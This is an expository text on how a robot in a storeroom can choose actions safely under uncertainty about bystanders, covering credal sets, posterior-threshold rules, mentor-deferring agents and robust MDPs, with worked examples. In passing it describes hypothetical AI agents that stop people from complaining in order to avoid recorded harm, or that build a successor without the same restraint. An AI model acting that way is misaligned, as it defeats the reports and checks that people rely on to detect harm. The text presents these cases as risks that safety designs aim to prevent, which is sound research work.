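In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain the choices as a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet may have rigged it. If they are right, Ellsberg's urns give little reason to use a set of probabilities in the storeroom, where nobody is trying to trick the robot. Levi's argument from missing evidence would still apply.

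### Ways to draw the set

A designer can state a lowest and a highest probability for each hypothesis. To find a plan's lower expectation, the robot first gives every hypothesis its lowest probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the hypothesis under which the plan does worst and raising each one to its highest probability before moving to the next, until none is left. The ranges below are illustrative.

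| Hypothesis | Range | Least favourable to the shortcut | Least favourable to the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Someone wants the west door | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Someone wants the east door | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Any movement of the crates would hurt someone | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Lower expectation** | | **5.40** | **5.60** |

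The robot takes the detour, even though the original probabilities, which favoured the shortcut, lie inside these ranges.

Another method is to ask several people and keep all their answers. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose a caretaker puts the probability that someone wants the east door at 0.05 and a forklift driver puts it at 0.40. With both priors in the set, the robot takes the detour. If the designer averages them to 0.225, the shortcut is worth 7.3 and the robot takes it instead.

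Averaging can also lose something on which the experts agree. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both experts think that two hiding places in the storeroom fill independently, but one gives each place a 1/3 chance of being occupied and the other gives it 2/3. The average puts the chance that both are occupied at 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Levi's convexity requirement still includes this average in the set. Including it doesn't change lower expectations, but it can change which plans are E-admissible, because a compromise plan may be best under an average of two priors but under neither of them alone.

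Sometimes we can get a range of probabilities without asking anyone. For example, if we don't know how the 20 hiding places are related, the chance that anyone is there could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.80.

### Contaminating a base prior

A designer who has a reasonable prior p but does not fully trust it can use a contamination set, which contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)·p + ε·q

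where q can be any distribution at all. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, note that one can read ε as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. The least favourable q puts all its weight on the worst hypothesis, so the lower expectation of a plan is

(1 − ε) × (expected value under p) + ε × (worst case)

With the four storeroom probabilities as p, this gives 8.12(1 − ε) − 10ε for the shortcut and 6.20(1 − ε) − 13ε for the detour. The shortcut's value is higher at every ε and falls below zero at about ε = 0.45, so the robot takes the shortcut up to that point, waits beyond it, and never takes the detour. The cause is again the hypothesis that any movement of the crates would hurt someone, which has a base probability of only 0.01, but q can raise it as far as ε allows. Levi's rule would permit the detour once ε passes about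 0.18, because q can also put all its weight on the east door.

Chen and colleagues deal with a more extreme form of this problem, in which losses have no upper limit and any ε above zero makes the worst case infinite. They use data to find a region that holds most of the probability, let q vary only inside it, and bound the losses outside it separately. A storeroom designer could similarly restrict q to the first three hypotheses, leaving the last one with no more than its small base probability. The robot then switches to the detour at an ε of about 0.28 and never waits.

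| Credal set | Shortcut | Detour | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base prior alone | 8.12 | 6.20 | 0 | Shortcut |
| A range for each hypothesis, as above | 5.40 | 5.60 | 0 | Detour |
| ε = 0.30, q on the first three hypotheses only | 5.08 | 5.24 | 0 | Detour |
| ε = 0.30, any q | 2.68 | 0.44 | 0 | Shortcut |
| ε = 0.50, any q | −0.94 | −3.40 | 0 | Wait |

The robot's choice therefore depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. At ε = 0.30, the set that allows any q contains every distribution in the restricted set, but with this larger set the robot goes back to blocking the east door.

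### Learning a set from data

Machine-learning researchers now build credal sets from data. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that these sets are appealing because the spread within each distribution represents randomness in the world, while the extent of the set represents lack of knowledge. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) lists several methods for building them. One is to train several networks and collect their predictions. Another is conformal prediction, which sets the size of the set by checking predictions against data held back from training. A third is relative likelihood, which keeps every distribution under which the data are at least α times as likely as under the best-fitting one.

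To apply relative likelihood to the example with two hypotheses, suppose the robot has records of k independent visits, and nobody wanted the east door during any of them. The probability of this record is (1 − p)^k, which is highest at p = 0, so the set contains every p up to 1 − α^(1/k). With α = 0.1, the upper end is 0.37 after five visits and 0.21 after ten, so the robot takes the detour after five visits and the shortcut after ten. A robot that used only the best estimate, p = 0, would take the shortcut after a single visit.

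In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a simulated car. The car could take a long, safe route or a short one through three hazardous cells. The short route gave a better average reward but led to a crash in about 27 per cent of drives. Three agents planned from fixed records with a varying number of observations of each hazardous cell.

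- The first agent maximised average reward using the best estimates, and always took the short route.
- Another used the same estimates but tried to limit the average loss in its worst cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. It still took the short route when it had few observations of the hazard.
- An agent that applied this risk measure to a credal set never crashed, however few observations it had.

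The credal set protects the car only while data are scarce. Once the records establish the crash probability, the set shrinks towards a single distribution, and only the risk measure keeps the car on the safe route. A robot that relied on lower expectation alone would eventually take the short route, because that route is better on average.

Löhr and colleagues also built a method for image classifiers that widens the set when a new image resembles few of the training images. On pictures of blood cells, the sets grew substantially as the researchers corrupted the images and accuracy fell, while the sets from other credal methods barely grew. A robot's set should also widen when it enters an unfamiliar building. But the method relies on the network's own measure of similarity, so it could miss a difference the network has not learned to represent.

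### Updating, and sets that never narrow

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. Suppose the probability that someone wants the east door lies between 0.05 and 0.40, and the robot looks once with a sensor that misses 10 per cent of people. If it sees nobody, the bounds fall to about 0.005 and 0.0625. The lower expectation of the shortcut rises from 5.2 to 9.25, so the robot takes it. The caretaker's and the forklift driver's estimates now both favour the shortcut.

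This fails if the designer tries to express complete ignorance by including every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Each independent empty look divides the odds that someone is there by ten. But for any odds after a look, the set contains a prior with odds ten times higher, so the updated set still contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1, however many times the robot looks. The shortcut's lower expectation therefore stays at −2, and the robot always takes the detour.

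The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia. It quotes the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on imprecise probability, as accepting that evidence cannot narrow a set of priors that makes no assumptions. Walley added that sets nearly as wide can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the designer caps the prior at 0.99, three looks that find nothing lower the upper end to 0.09. A contamination set also avoids the problem if ε is below 1 and the base prior gives every hypothesis some probability.

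Another proposal is to discard priors that made the evidence very unlikely. If the cut-off is one tenth of the likelihood under the best prior, two empty looks remove every prior above about 0.91, and the remaining priors update to at most 0.09. The encyclopedia notes that this approach still needs a precise formulation.

### Evidence that widens the set

Evidence can also make a credal set wider, which is known as dilation. Suppose the robot is certain that someone is behind the shelves, and every distribution in its set gives each door a probability of 0.5. A light on the wall turns green if the person wants one door and red if they want the other. The robot has no idea which colour means which door, so its probability that green means west ranges from 0 to 1. The light turns green. Under each distribution, the probability of the west door now equals the probability that green means west,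 so it ranges from 0 to 1 across the set instead of being exactly 0.5. A red light would have had the same effect.

The philosopher Roger White used a coin puzzle with this structure to argue against credal sets. If the robot knows that its range will be 0 to 1 whichever colour appears, it seems odd for the robot to start at 0.5. Defenders reply that each committee member has updated correctly. A member confident that green means west should treat a green light as good evidence for the west door, and one confident of the opposite should not. The members agreed about the door only because they had not yet used their different opinions about the light.

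### Objections to using a set

One Bayesian objection is that the designer has replaced one unjustified number with two. In the example with two hypotheses, raising the upper end from 0.24 to 0.26 changes the choice from the shortcut to the detour. But a single prior has the same threshold at 0.25, and with a set the designer doesn't need an exact figure when every defensible upper end lies on the same side of it. The objection is stronger against the shape of the set, since no evidence in the storeroom shows which hypotheses q should be allowed to favour.

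Another objection concerns choices made in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lower expectation refuses both, although together they guarantee a profit of 5. A person who knows that both bets are coming can avoid this mistake, because adding B to A turns a gamble into a certain gain. A robot should therefore apply the lower expectation to whole policies instead of single moves.

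Dilation causes a more serious problem. Suppose the detour is unavailable, so the robot must either take the shortcut or wait. Before the robot sees the light, the shortcut's expected value is 0.5·10 − 0.5·2 = 4. After it sees either colour, the shortcut's lower expectation is −2, so the robot waits and gets 0. If it foresees this, it will give up anything less than 4 units to avoid seeing the light. It is also inconsistent over time, because after seeing the light it rejects the plan it judged best beforehand.

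In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) construct a similar case with two urns and a bet. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior avoids this problem if it maximises expected value, because free evidence cannot lower the value it expects. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs are reasons to reject the whole approach. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown.

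Bradley and Steele attribute the problem to the decision rule, so they keep the set of probabilities and change the rule. They favour one that excludes an option only if another option is better under every distribution in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to give something up to avoid evidence, though it sometimes permits this. However, once the light has come on, the rule excludes neither taking the shortcut nor waiting, so the robot still needs a way to choose between them. If the designer uses the lower expectation as a tie-breaker, the robot will again foresee that it will wait, and the same problem returns.

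A designer could instead have the robot choose a complete policy in advance and keep to it. The best policy under the original set is to take the shortcut whatever the light shows, so the robot has no reason to avoid looking. This restores consistency but is not necessarily safe, because the robot has an even chance of blocking the door the person wants. A robot that looks and then waits harms nobody. If protecting the bystander matters more than finishing the task, the designer may reasonably accept the inconsistency and require the robot to look.

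## Cutting the list by posterior probability

A designer who accepts a single prior can keep the worst-case rule and remove the least probable hypotheses before applying it. The robot starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and drops hypotheses whose posterior probability falls below a plausibility threshold. In the storeroom, this can remove the hypothesis that any movement of the crates would hurt someone, which made the robot wait despite having a probability of only 0.01. But the same threshold may later remove the hypothesis that a person is present when someone is there.

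### Three rules

Each rule starts by ranking the hypotheses from the most to the least probable.

- The ratio rule: divide the probability of each hypothesis by that of the top one, and keep the hypothesis if the result is at least c. The robot used a version of this rule when it kept every pair of goal and λ that was at least a tenth as likely as the best pair.
- The share rule: go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities, and stop as soon as the total exceeds β. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this rule for an agent that then plans for the worst case. (For continuous quantities, the result is a credible region instead of a list.)
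- The running-total rule: add the probability of each hypothesis to the probabilities of all those above it, and keep the hypothesis if it makes up at least a fraction α of that total. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use it for an agent that imitates a person. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use it to estimate the risk of an action.

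The storeroom hypotheses score as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Ratio to the top one | Total so far | Fraction of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Someone wants the west door | 0.15 | 0.214 | 0.85 | 0.176 |
| Someone wants the east door | 0.14 | 0.200 | 0.99 | 0.141 |
| Any movement of the crates would hurt someone | 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

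With β = 0.8, the share rule keeps the first two hypotheses. The shortcut's worst case is 10 and the detour's is 3, so the robot takes the shortcut. With β = 0.9, the rule keeps three hypotheses, the shortcut's worst case falls to −2, and the robot takes the detour. With β = 0.995, the rule keeps all four and the robot waits. The running-total rule gives the same three results at α = 0.15, 0.1 and 0.005, and the ratio rule gives them at c = 0.21, 0.1 and 0.01.

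The rules differ more on long lists. Given 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, the ratio rule keeps them all, and the share rule with β = 0.9 keeps 901. The running-total rule with α = 0.01 keeps only 100, because the hundredth makes up exactly one hundredth of the total so far. The shorter list makes the worst case easier to compute, but the robot has discarded 90 per cent of the probability, and which hypotheses it keeps depends only on how it breaks ties.

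### Why the truth tends to stay in the set

Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for the running-total rule. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the set after every observation. While it is in the set, an action's real risk is at most the highest risk it has under any hypothesis in the set. The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on one another and on the agent's actions, as they do for a robot whose movements determine what it sees.

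The proof follows the quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the truth. A large W means that the evidence has misled the robot. When the robot observes z, Bayes' rule changes W by the factor

P_mix(z) / P_true(z)

P_true(z) is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to z, and P_mix(z) is the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses gave to it, weighted by their current posteriors. Since the true hypothesis generates the observations, the expected value of this factor is

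Σ P_true(z) · P_mix(z) / P_true(z) = Σ P_mix(z) ≤ 1

where the sum covers every z that is possible under the truth. On average, then, W never grows. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

Suppose someone who wants the east door really is behind the shelves, and the robot looks with a sensor that misses 10 per cent of people. W starts at 1/0.14, or 7.14. If the sensor detects the person, the probability of the east-door hypothesis rises to 0.467 and W falls to 2.14. If it misses them, the probability falls to 0.019 and W rises to 52.1. The average value of W after the look is 0.9 × 2.14 + 0.1 × 52.1 = 7.14, the same as before.

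The next step uses Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and never grows on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a one in twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold, investors could expect a profit from buying it and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price never grows on average. The probability that the truth's posterior ever falls to δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α, and any hypothesis with a posterior above α passes the test because the running total cannot exceed 1.

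The same argument covers the other two rules. The ratio rule requires c to be less than δ times the prior probability of the truth, and the share rule requires 1 − β to be less than the same product. Setting β = 0.9 does not by itself keep each possible bystander in the set 90 per cent of the time. For example, a bystander whom any movement would hurt is outside the set from the start.

No better guarantee is possible in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation probability δ, a rival hypothesis gives it probability 1, and both assign the same probabilities to all later observations. With probability δ, that first observation occurs and the posterior of the true hypothesis falls permanently to about δ times its prior (if that prior is small). A person in the sensor's blind spot is a similar case, because looking again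 from the same place does not help.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the designer wants the hypothesis that a person needs the east door to stay in the set with a probability of at least 0.95 if it is true. Its prior is 0.14, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. This is far below the hypothesis's current score of 0.141 because the guarantee has to allow for misleading evidence later. But the hypothesis that any movement would hurt someone scores 0.010, so it stays in the set too, and the robot waits. To exclude it, the designer must set α above 0.010, which raises the lowest δ they can guarantee for the east-door hypothesis to just over 0.07.

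The wait can be short if the robot looks around while waiting. Suppose α is 0.0069 and the sensor's misses are independent. One empty look lowers the last hypothesis's score to about 0.0014, which removes it from the set but leaves both doors, so the robot takes the detour. A second empty look removes both doors, and the robot takes the shortcut. For the robot to drop someone who wants the east door, the sensor would have to miss them twice, which has a probability of 0.01. With α = 0.1, one miss is enough, so the probability of dropping them on the first look is 0.1.

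Other thresholds give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior of the truth. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) keep a hypothesis if its posterior is above δ times its prior. The truth stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided every hypothesis has nonzero prior probability. A poor prior makes the set wider but leaves the guarantee intact. They suggest a uniform prior for someone with no idea what the truth is.

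*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for a ratio rule that compares likelihoods and ignores the priors. With N hypotheses, the robot keeps each one whose likelihood is at least δ/N times the highest. Dividing by N is necessary because the robot picks the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data, and any of the others could fit better than the true one by luck. With four hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 1/80 of the highest likelihood.

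| Rule | Before looking | After one empty look | After two empty looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, α = 0.1 | Detour | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Running total, α = 0.0069 | Wait | Detour | Shortcut |
| Posterior above 0.05 of its own prior | Wait | Wait | Shortcut |
| Likelihood at least 1/80 of the highest | Wait | Wait | Shortcut |

Under the rules in the last two rows, the robot never takes the detour here. Seeing no one is equally strong evidence against each person who might be there, so these rules keep or drop the last hypothesis together with the two door hypotheses. To drop only the last hypothesis, the robot needs either evidence specific to it or a prior that the designer is willing to trust.

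Bengio and colleagues also have a method without a threshold. For each action, the robot finds the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and harm, and evaluates the action as if that hypothesis were true. For the shortcut, the east door has a product of 0.14 × 12 = 1.68 and the last hypothesis has 0.01 × 20 = 0.20, so the robot assumes the east door. For the detour, it assumes the west door. The shortcut is then worth −2, the detour 3 and waiting 0, so the robot takes the detour.

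The guarantee for this method is weaker. It requires independent observations from a single distribution and hypotheses that all make different predictions, and it holds only after an unknown number of observations. The storeroom doesn't meet these conditions, because empty looks never distinguish someone who wants the west door from someone who wants the east one. Without these conditions, Bengio and colleagues can only bound the true harm by the highest product divided by δ times the prior of the truth. If the truth is the east-door hypothesis and δ is 0.05, that bound for the shortcut is 1.68/(0.05 × 0.14) = 240 units, twelve times the greatest harm in the table.

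### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on the exploding bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to explode the machine. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

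A safety filter checks every arm before the agent chooses, and rejects it if the estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit C. If the filter rejects every arm, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four filters over 10,000 episodes:

- A cheating filter that knows the hidden list, which serves as a benchmark.
- A filter that averages the risk over all lists, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
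- A filter that takes the highest risk among the lists kept by the running-total rule.
- A filter that uses the list with the highest product of posterior probability and risk.

With α close to 0, the running-total filter rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little, even when C was fairly high. With α close to 1, the filter rarely rejected anything and the agent died often. The extra risk raised its reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain. With middling values of α, the filter performed much like the averaging filter, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The filter based on the highest product was about as cautious as the running-total filter with a low α, although the experiment violated its assumptions.

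These results are not very encouraging for the running-total rule. At moderate thresholds it had no consistent advantage over simple averaging, and the low thresholds that made it safer also stopped the agent from doing much. The guarantee applies only at very low thresholds here because the true list has a prior of 1/1,024. A δ of 0.05 requires α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the guarantee is vacuous.

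Bengio and colleagues compared the estimated risks with the true ones in a separate test, where the agent chose arms at random with no filter and no explosions. At larger values of α, the estimates were too high much more often than the guarantee requires. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the estimates at large α were usually too low. The high overall rate of overestimates came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A designer who tests a threshold should therefore count errors on dangerous actions separately.

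Even the cheating filter allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of about 0.93. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore uses two limits. One blocks any output that would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of giving no output, and the other caps the total extra risk over the whole period of use. A storeroom robot that makes hundreds of trips a day would need both.

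### Asking for help

A very low α limits the agent less if it can ask somebody. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed uses the running-total rule to choose a set of models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as the probability of asking the person to act.

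In their toy example, the person chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and there are 531,441 possible models of the person. With α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the person for a recommendation about 487 times on average in runs of 32,768 steps. A client needs a restaurant on three steps in eight, so the person made about 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs. The theoretical limit on the number of requests grows as 1/α³, so making α ten times smaller raises the limit a thousandfold, but the imitator made far fewer requests here than the limit allows.

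Cohen and Hutter give a similar option to an agent that pursues rewards. The agent applies the share rule to its models of the world and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value. It also has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can take over. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

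Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. At any level of caution, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Events without precedent

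Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody told the storeroom robot about a fire hatch and nothing has ever blocked it. The probability that the agent never blocks the hatch before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (k·w)

Here w is the prior of the true model of the world, and k times w is the prior of an altered copy of that model. The copy makes the same predictions until something blocks the hatch, and then gives zero reward forever.

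Until something blocks the hatch, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the truth, so the copy's posterior stays at k times the truth's. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, blocking the hatch has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better action or lets the mentor act. With w = 0.14 and k = 0.1, for example, β must be at least 0.9993 to bring the risk down to 0.05.

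The designer doesn't have to describe the hatch, or even know that it exists, which makes this result attractive for harms missing from the list of goals. The assumptions are demanding, however:

- The true model of the world has a positive prior, and so does one of the agent's models of the mentor.
- The agent's list contains the altered copies. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, provided that a program can also recognise the event within suitable limits.
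- True rewards always stay above some positive number, so that zero is worse than anything that really happens.

The result also protects people only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the event. Once something has blocked the hatch, the argument no longer applies, because the evidence can show that the altered copy was wrong. The agent is just as reluctant to cause a good event for the first time, such as freeing a jammed door. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and their performance results apply only in the long run.

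In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) replace the set of models with a single prior that allows for a very large negative reward, −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has always received good rewards then has much to lose by trying anything new. It maximises expected value and hands control to a mentor when that value falls to −1 or lower. They prove that the agent learns to do about as well as the best of several mentors, and they bound how quickly its shortfall can accumulate. The 2020 result covered only one mentor and gave no rate.

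In this design, L takes over the role of β. The agent is sure never to cause an event before a mentor does only if L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Ebtekar and Cohen note that no computer can run the agent exactly and that the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones. It might also build a successor without the same restraint.

It also helps to keep hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish from the truth when reports of harm are unreliable. Suppose the robot learns about harm from complaints. One hypothesis is that harm occurs when someone is hurt, and another is that it occurs when someone complains. As long as everyone who is hurt complains, both fit equally well and their relative weight stays the same. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both in the set. The robot can then avoid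 a plan that would stop people from complaining, because hurting them would still count as harm under the first hypothesis.

### Dependence on the prior

The running-total guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which the designer doesn't know. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below this prior, but say they can't give general guidance on estimating it. The designer could decide which bystanders need protection and use the smallest prior among the corresponding hypotheses. In the storeroom example, protecting all four hypotheses at δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.0005.

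The prior on a hypothesis the designer doubts matters just as much. Suppose the designer gives the last hypothesis a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01 and moves the other 0.005 to the empty room. A threshold of α = 0.0069 now excludes that hypothesis, so the robot takes the detour, and the east-door person keeps the 0.95 guarantee. A difference of half a percentage point therefore determines whether the robot waits or acts, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which figure is right.

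A common suggestion is to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior. Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, favours theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. This approach has the same problems as it does with Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of behaviour. The ranking depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda see no clear grounds for choosing one. The simplest hypothesis may also be wrong. For example, "any movement of the crates would hurt someone" is shorter than a description of two doors and the people who use them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit any amount of data.

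Evidence can make the choice of prior less important. Both papers on mentors suggest letting the mentor act for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This usually gives the truth a much higher starting value, but it can't help if the truth's original prior was zero. How quickly the truth gains probability depends on how much the hypotheses disagree. If half of them confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation can nearly double the probability of the truth. If each wrong hypothesis differs from the truth at only one moment, observations eliminate them one by one and the probability of the truth rises very slowly.

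### Dependence on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses

Suppose the designer replaces the single east-door hypothesis with fourteen, one for each employee who might want that door. Each hypothesis now has a probability of 0.01. With α = 0.1, the running-total rule drops all fourteen, as the place-by-place cut dropped all 20 hiding places, so the robot takes the shortcut. The ratio rule with c = 0.1 also drops all fourteen, with the same result.

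The share rule handles this better. With β = 0.9, it has to add six hypotheses with a probability of 0.01 each to pass the threshold, and at least five of them must concern the east door. But the sixth might be the hypothesis that any movement would hurt someone, so whether the robot takes the detour or waits depends on how it breaks ties.

Dividing a harmless hypothesis can also change the result. With c = 0.05, the ratio rule keeps three hypotheses and the robot takes the detour. If the designer divides "nobody is there" into seven equally probable reasons for the room being empty, the west door becomes the top hypothesis, at 0.15. The last hypothesis rises from 0.014 to 0.067 of the top hypothesis's probability, which is above c, so it enters the set and the robot waits. The running-total rule avoids this particular problem because the last hypothesis still makes up 0.01 of the total.

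The designer can fix this by updating the detailed hypotheses separately, adding up the probabilities of those that imply the same harm under every plan, and applying the threshold to the groups. The fourteen employees then count as one group with a probability of 0.14, and the robot takes the detour again. Grouping doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the probability of a group is never lower than that of any member. The designer still has to decide how similar two harms must be to count as the same. If each employee would lose a slightly different amount of time at a blocked door, a strict definition would separate them again, and the robot would go back to blocking the door.

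## Building ambiguity sets for robust Markov decision processes

So far, the value of every plan has been given for each hypothesis about the storeroom. When a person moves around the room, the robot has to calculate these values, because the harm it does depends on where the person goes over many steps. The usual tool is the robust MDP, which uses a set of possible transition probabilities called the ambiguity set. The designer has to make this set wide enough given the available data, and its shape should correspond to people who could exist.

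### How a bystander enters the robot's MDP

The state now has to include the person's position as well as those of the robot and the crates. For each bystander model m, the robot averages over what the person might do:

P_m(s′|s, a) = Σ P_m(b|s) · T(s′|s, a, b), summed over the person's actions b

P_m(b|s) is the probability that the person takes action b in state s, and T gives the next state once both have acted. At λ = 3, for example, a person who wants the west door steps west with probability 0.95, as before, so the person's position shifts west with that probability in the robot's MDP. Each pair of a goal and a λ gives one complete set of transition probabilities.

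The goal also changes the reward, because a blocked door harms only someone who wants it. At λ = 0, a person who wants the west door and one who wants the east door move in the same way, but the shortcut harms only the second. Each member of the set should therefore pair transition probabilities with the corresponding harm term.

How the designer records harm also affects how hard the computation is. Grand-Clément shows that when transitions and rewards are both uncertain, even evaluating a fixed plan can be NP-hard if rewards depend on the next state. (No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.) For the same class of sets, the problem is tractable if rewards depend only on the current state and action. It is therefore better to attach the penalty to the state where the person stands at the blocked door than to the step that took them there.

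### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary MDP planner computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′)·v(s′) ]

𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. Robust MDPs go back at least to 1973, but the modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published this approach. To solve the equation, the robot starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99 per cent of it.

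The equation assumes that the planner may pick the worst p separately for every state and action. A set that permits this is called rectangular, because any horizontal position in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical one. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the choices for different states separate but lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. The best plan may then have to randomise between actions.

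### How much data the set needs

Suppose the robot knows that a person is standing between the shelves. In ten earlier cases, people went to the west door seven times and the east door once, and stayed where they were twice. As before, the shortcut earns 10 and does 12 units of harm if the person goes east, and the detour earns 7 and does 4 units of harm if the person goes west.

A common ambiguity set is the L1 ball, which contains every distribution p with

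Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ

where p̄ is the estimate from the data and ψ is the radius. Shifting 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another uses 0.2 of the radius, and no two distributions are more than 2 apart. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare three ways to build such sets. The most widely used radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value:

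ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(S·A·2^S / δ) )

Here n is the number of observations for that state and action, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The factor S·A appears because the guarantee must hold for all states and actions at once, and the factor 2^S appears because it must hold for every group of outcomes.

In the example, the person can be in three places, so S = 3. Neither of the robot's plans affects where the person goes, so A = 1. With δ = 0.1, the radius is 1.05 at n = 10 and 0.33 at n = 100. After ten observations, the probability that the person goes east could be as high as 0.62, although the estimate is 0.10.

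Petrik and Russell's second method uses a prior. The designer computes the posterior distribution of p and takes the smallest ball around its mean that holds at least 1 − δ/(S·A) of the posterior probability, or 0.967 here. To estimate the radius, the designer draws many samples from the posterior, sorts them by their distance from the mean, and takes the smallest distance that covers this share of them. With a uniform prior, the ten observations give a mean of 0.62 for west, 0.15 for east and 0.23 for staying, and a radius of 0.58.

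Both balls give a stronger guarantee than the robot needs. If p is in the ball, the guarantee holds for every plan and every value function, but the robot will use only one of each. For the shortcut, only the probability that the person goes east matters, not how the rest divides between west and staying. The posterior puts this probability below 0.37 with 0.967 certainty.

Petrik and Russell's third method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), exploits this. There is a circularity to deal with, because the value function depends on the set and the set depends on the value function. RSVF handles it as follows:

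1. Start with a guess for the value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest L1 ball that gives a safe estimate for every value function collected so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function.
4. Stop if the balls are also safe for the new value function. Otherwise, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The loop may never stop on its own, but the designer can end it at any point by using the second method's balls wherever the test still fails.

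| Method | Radius | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
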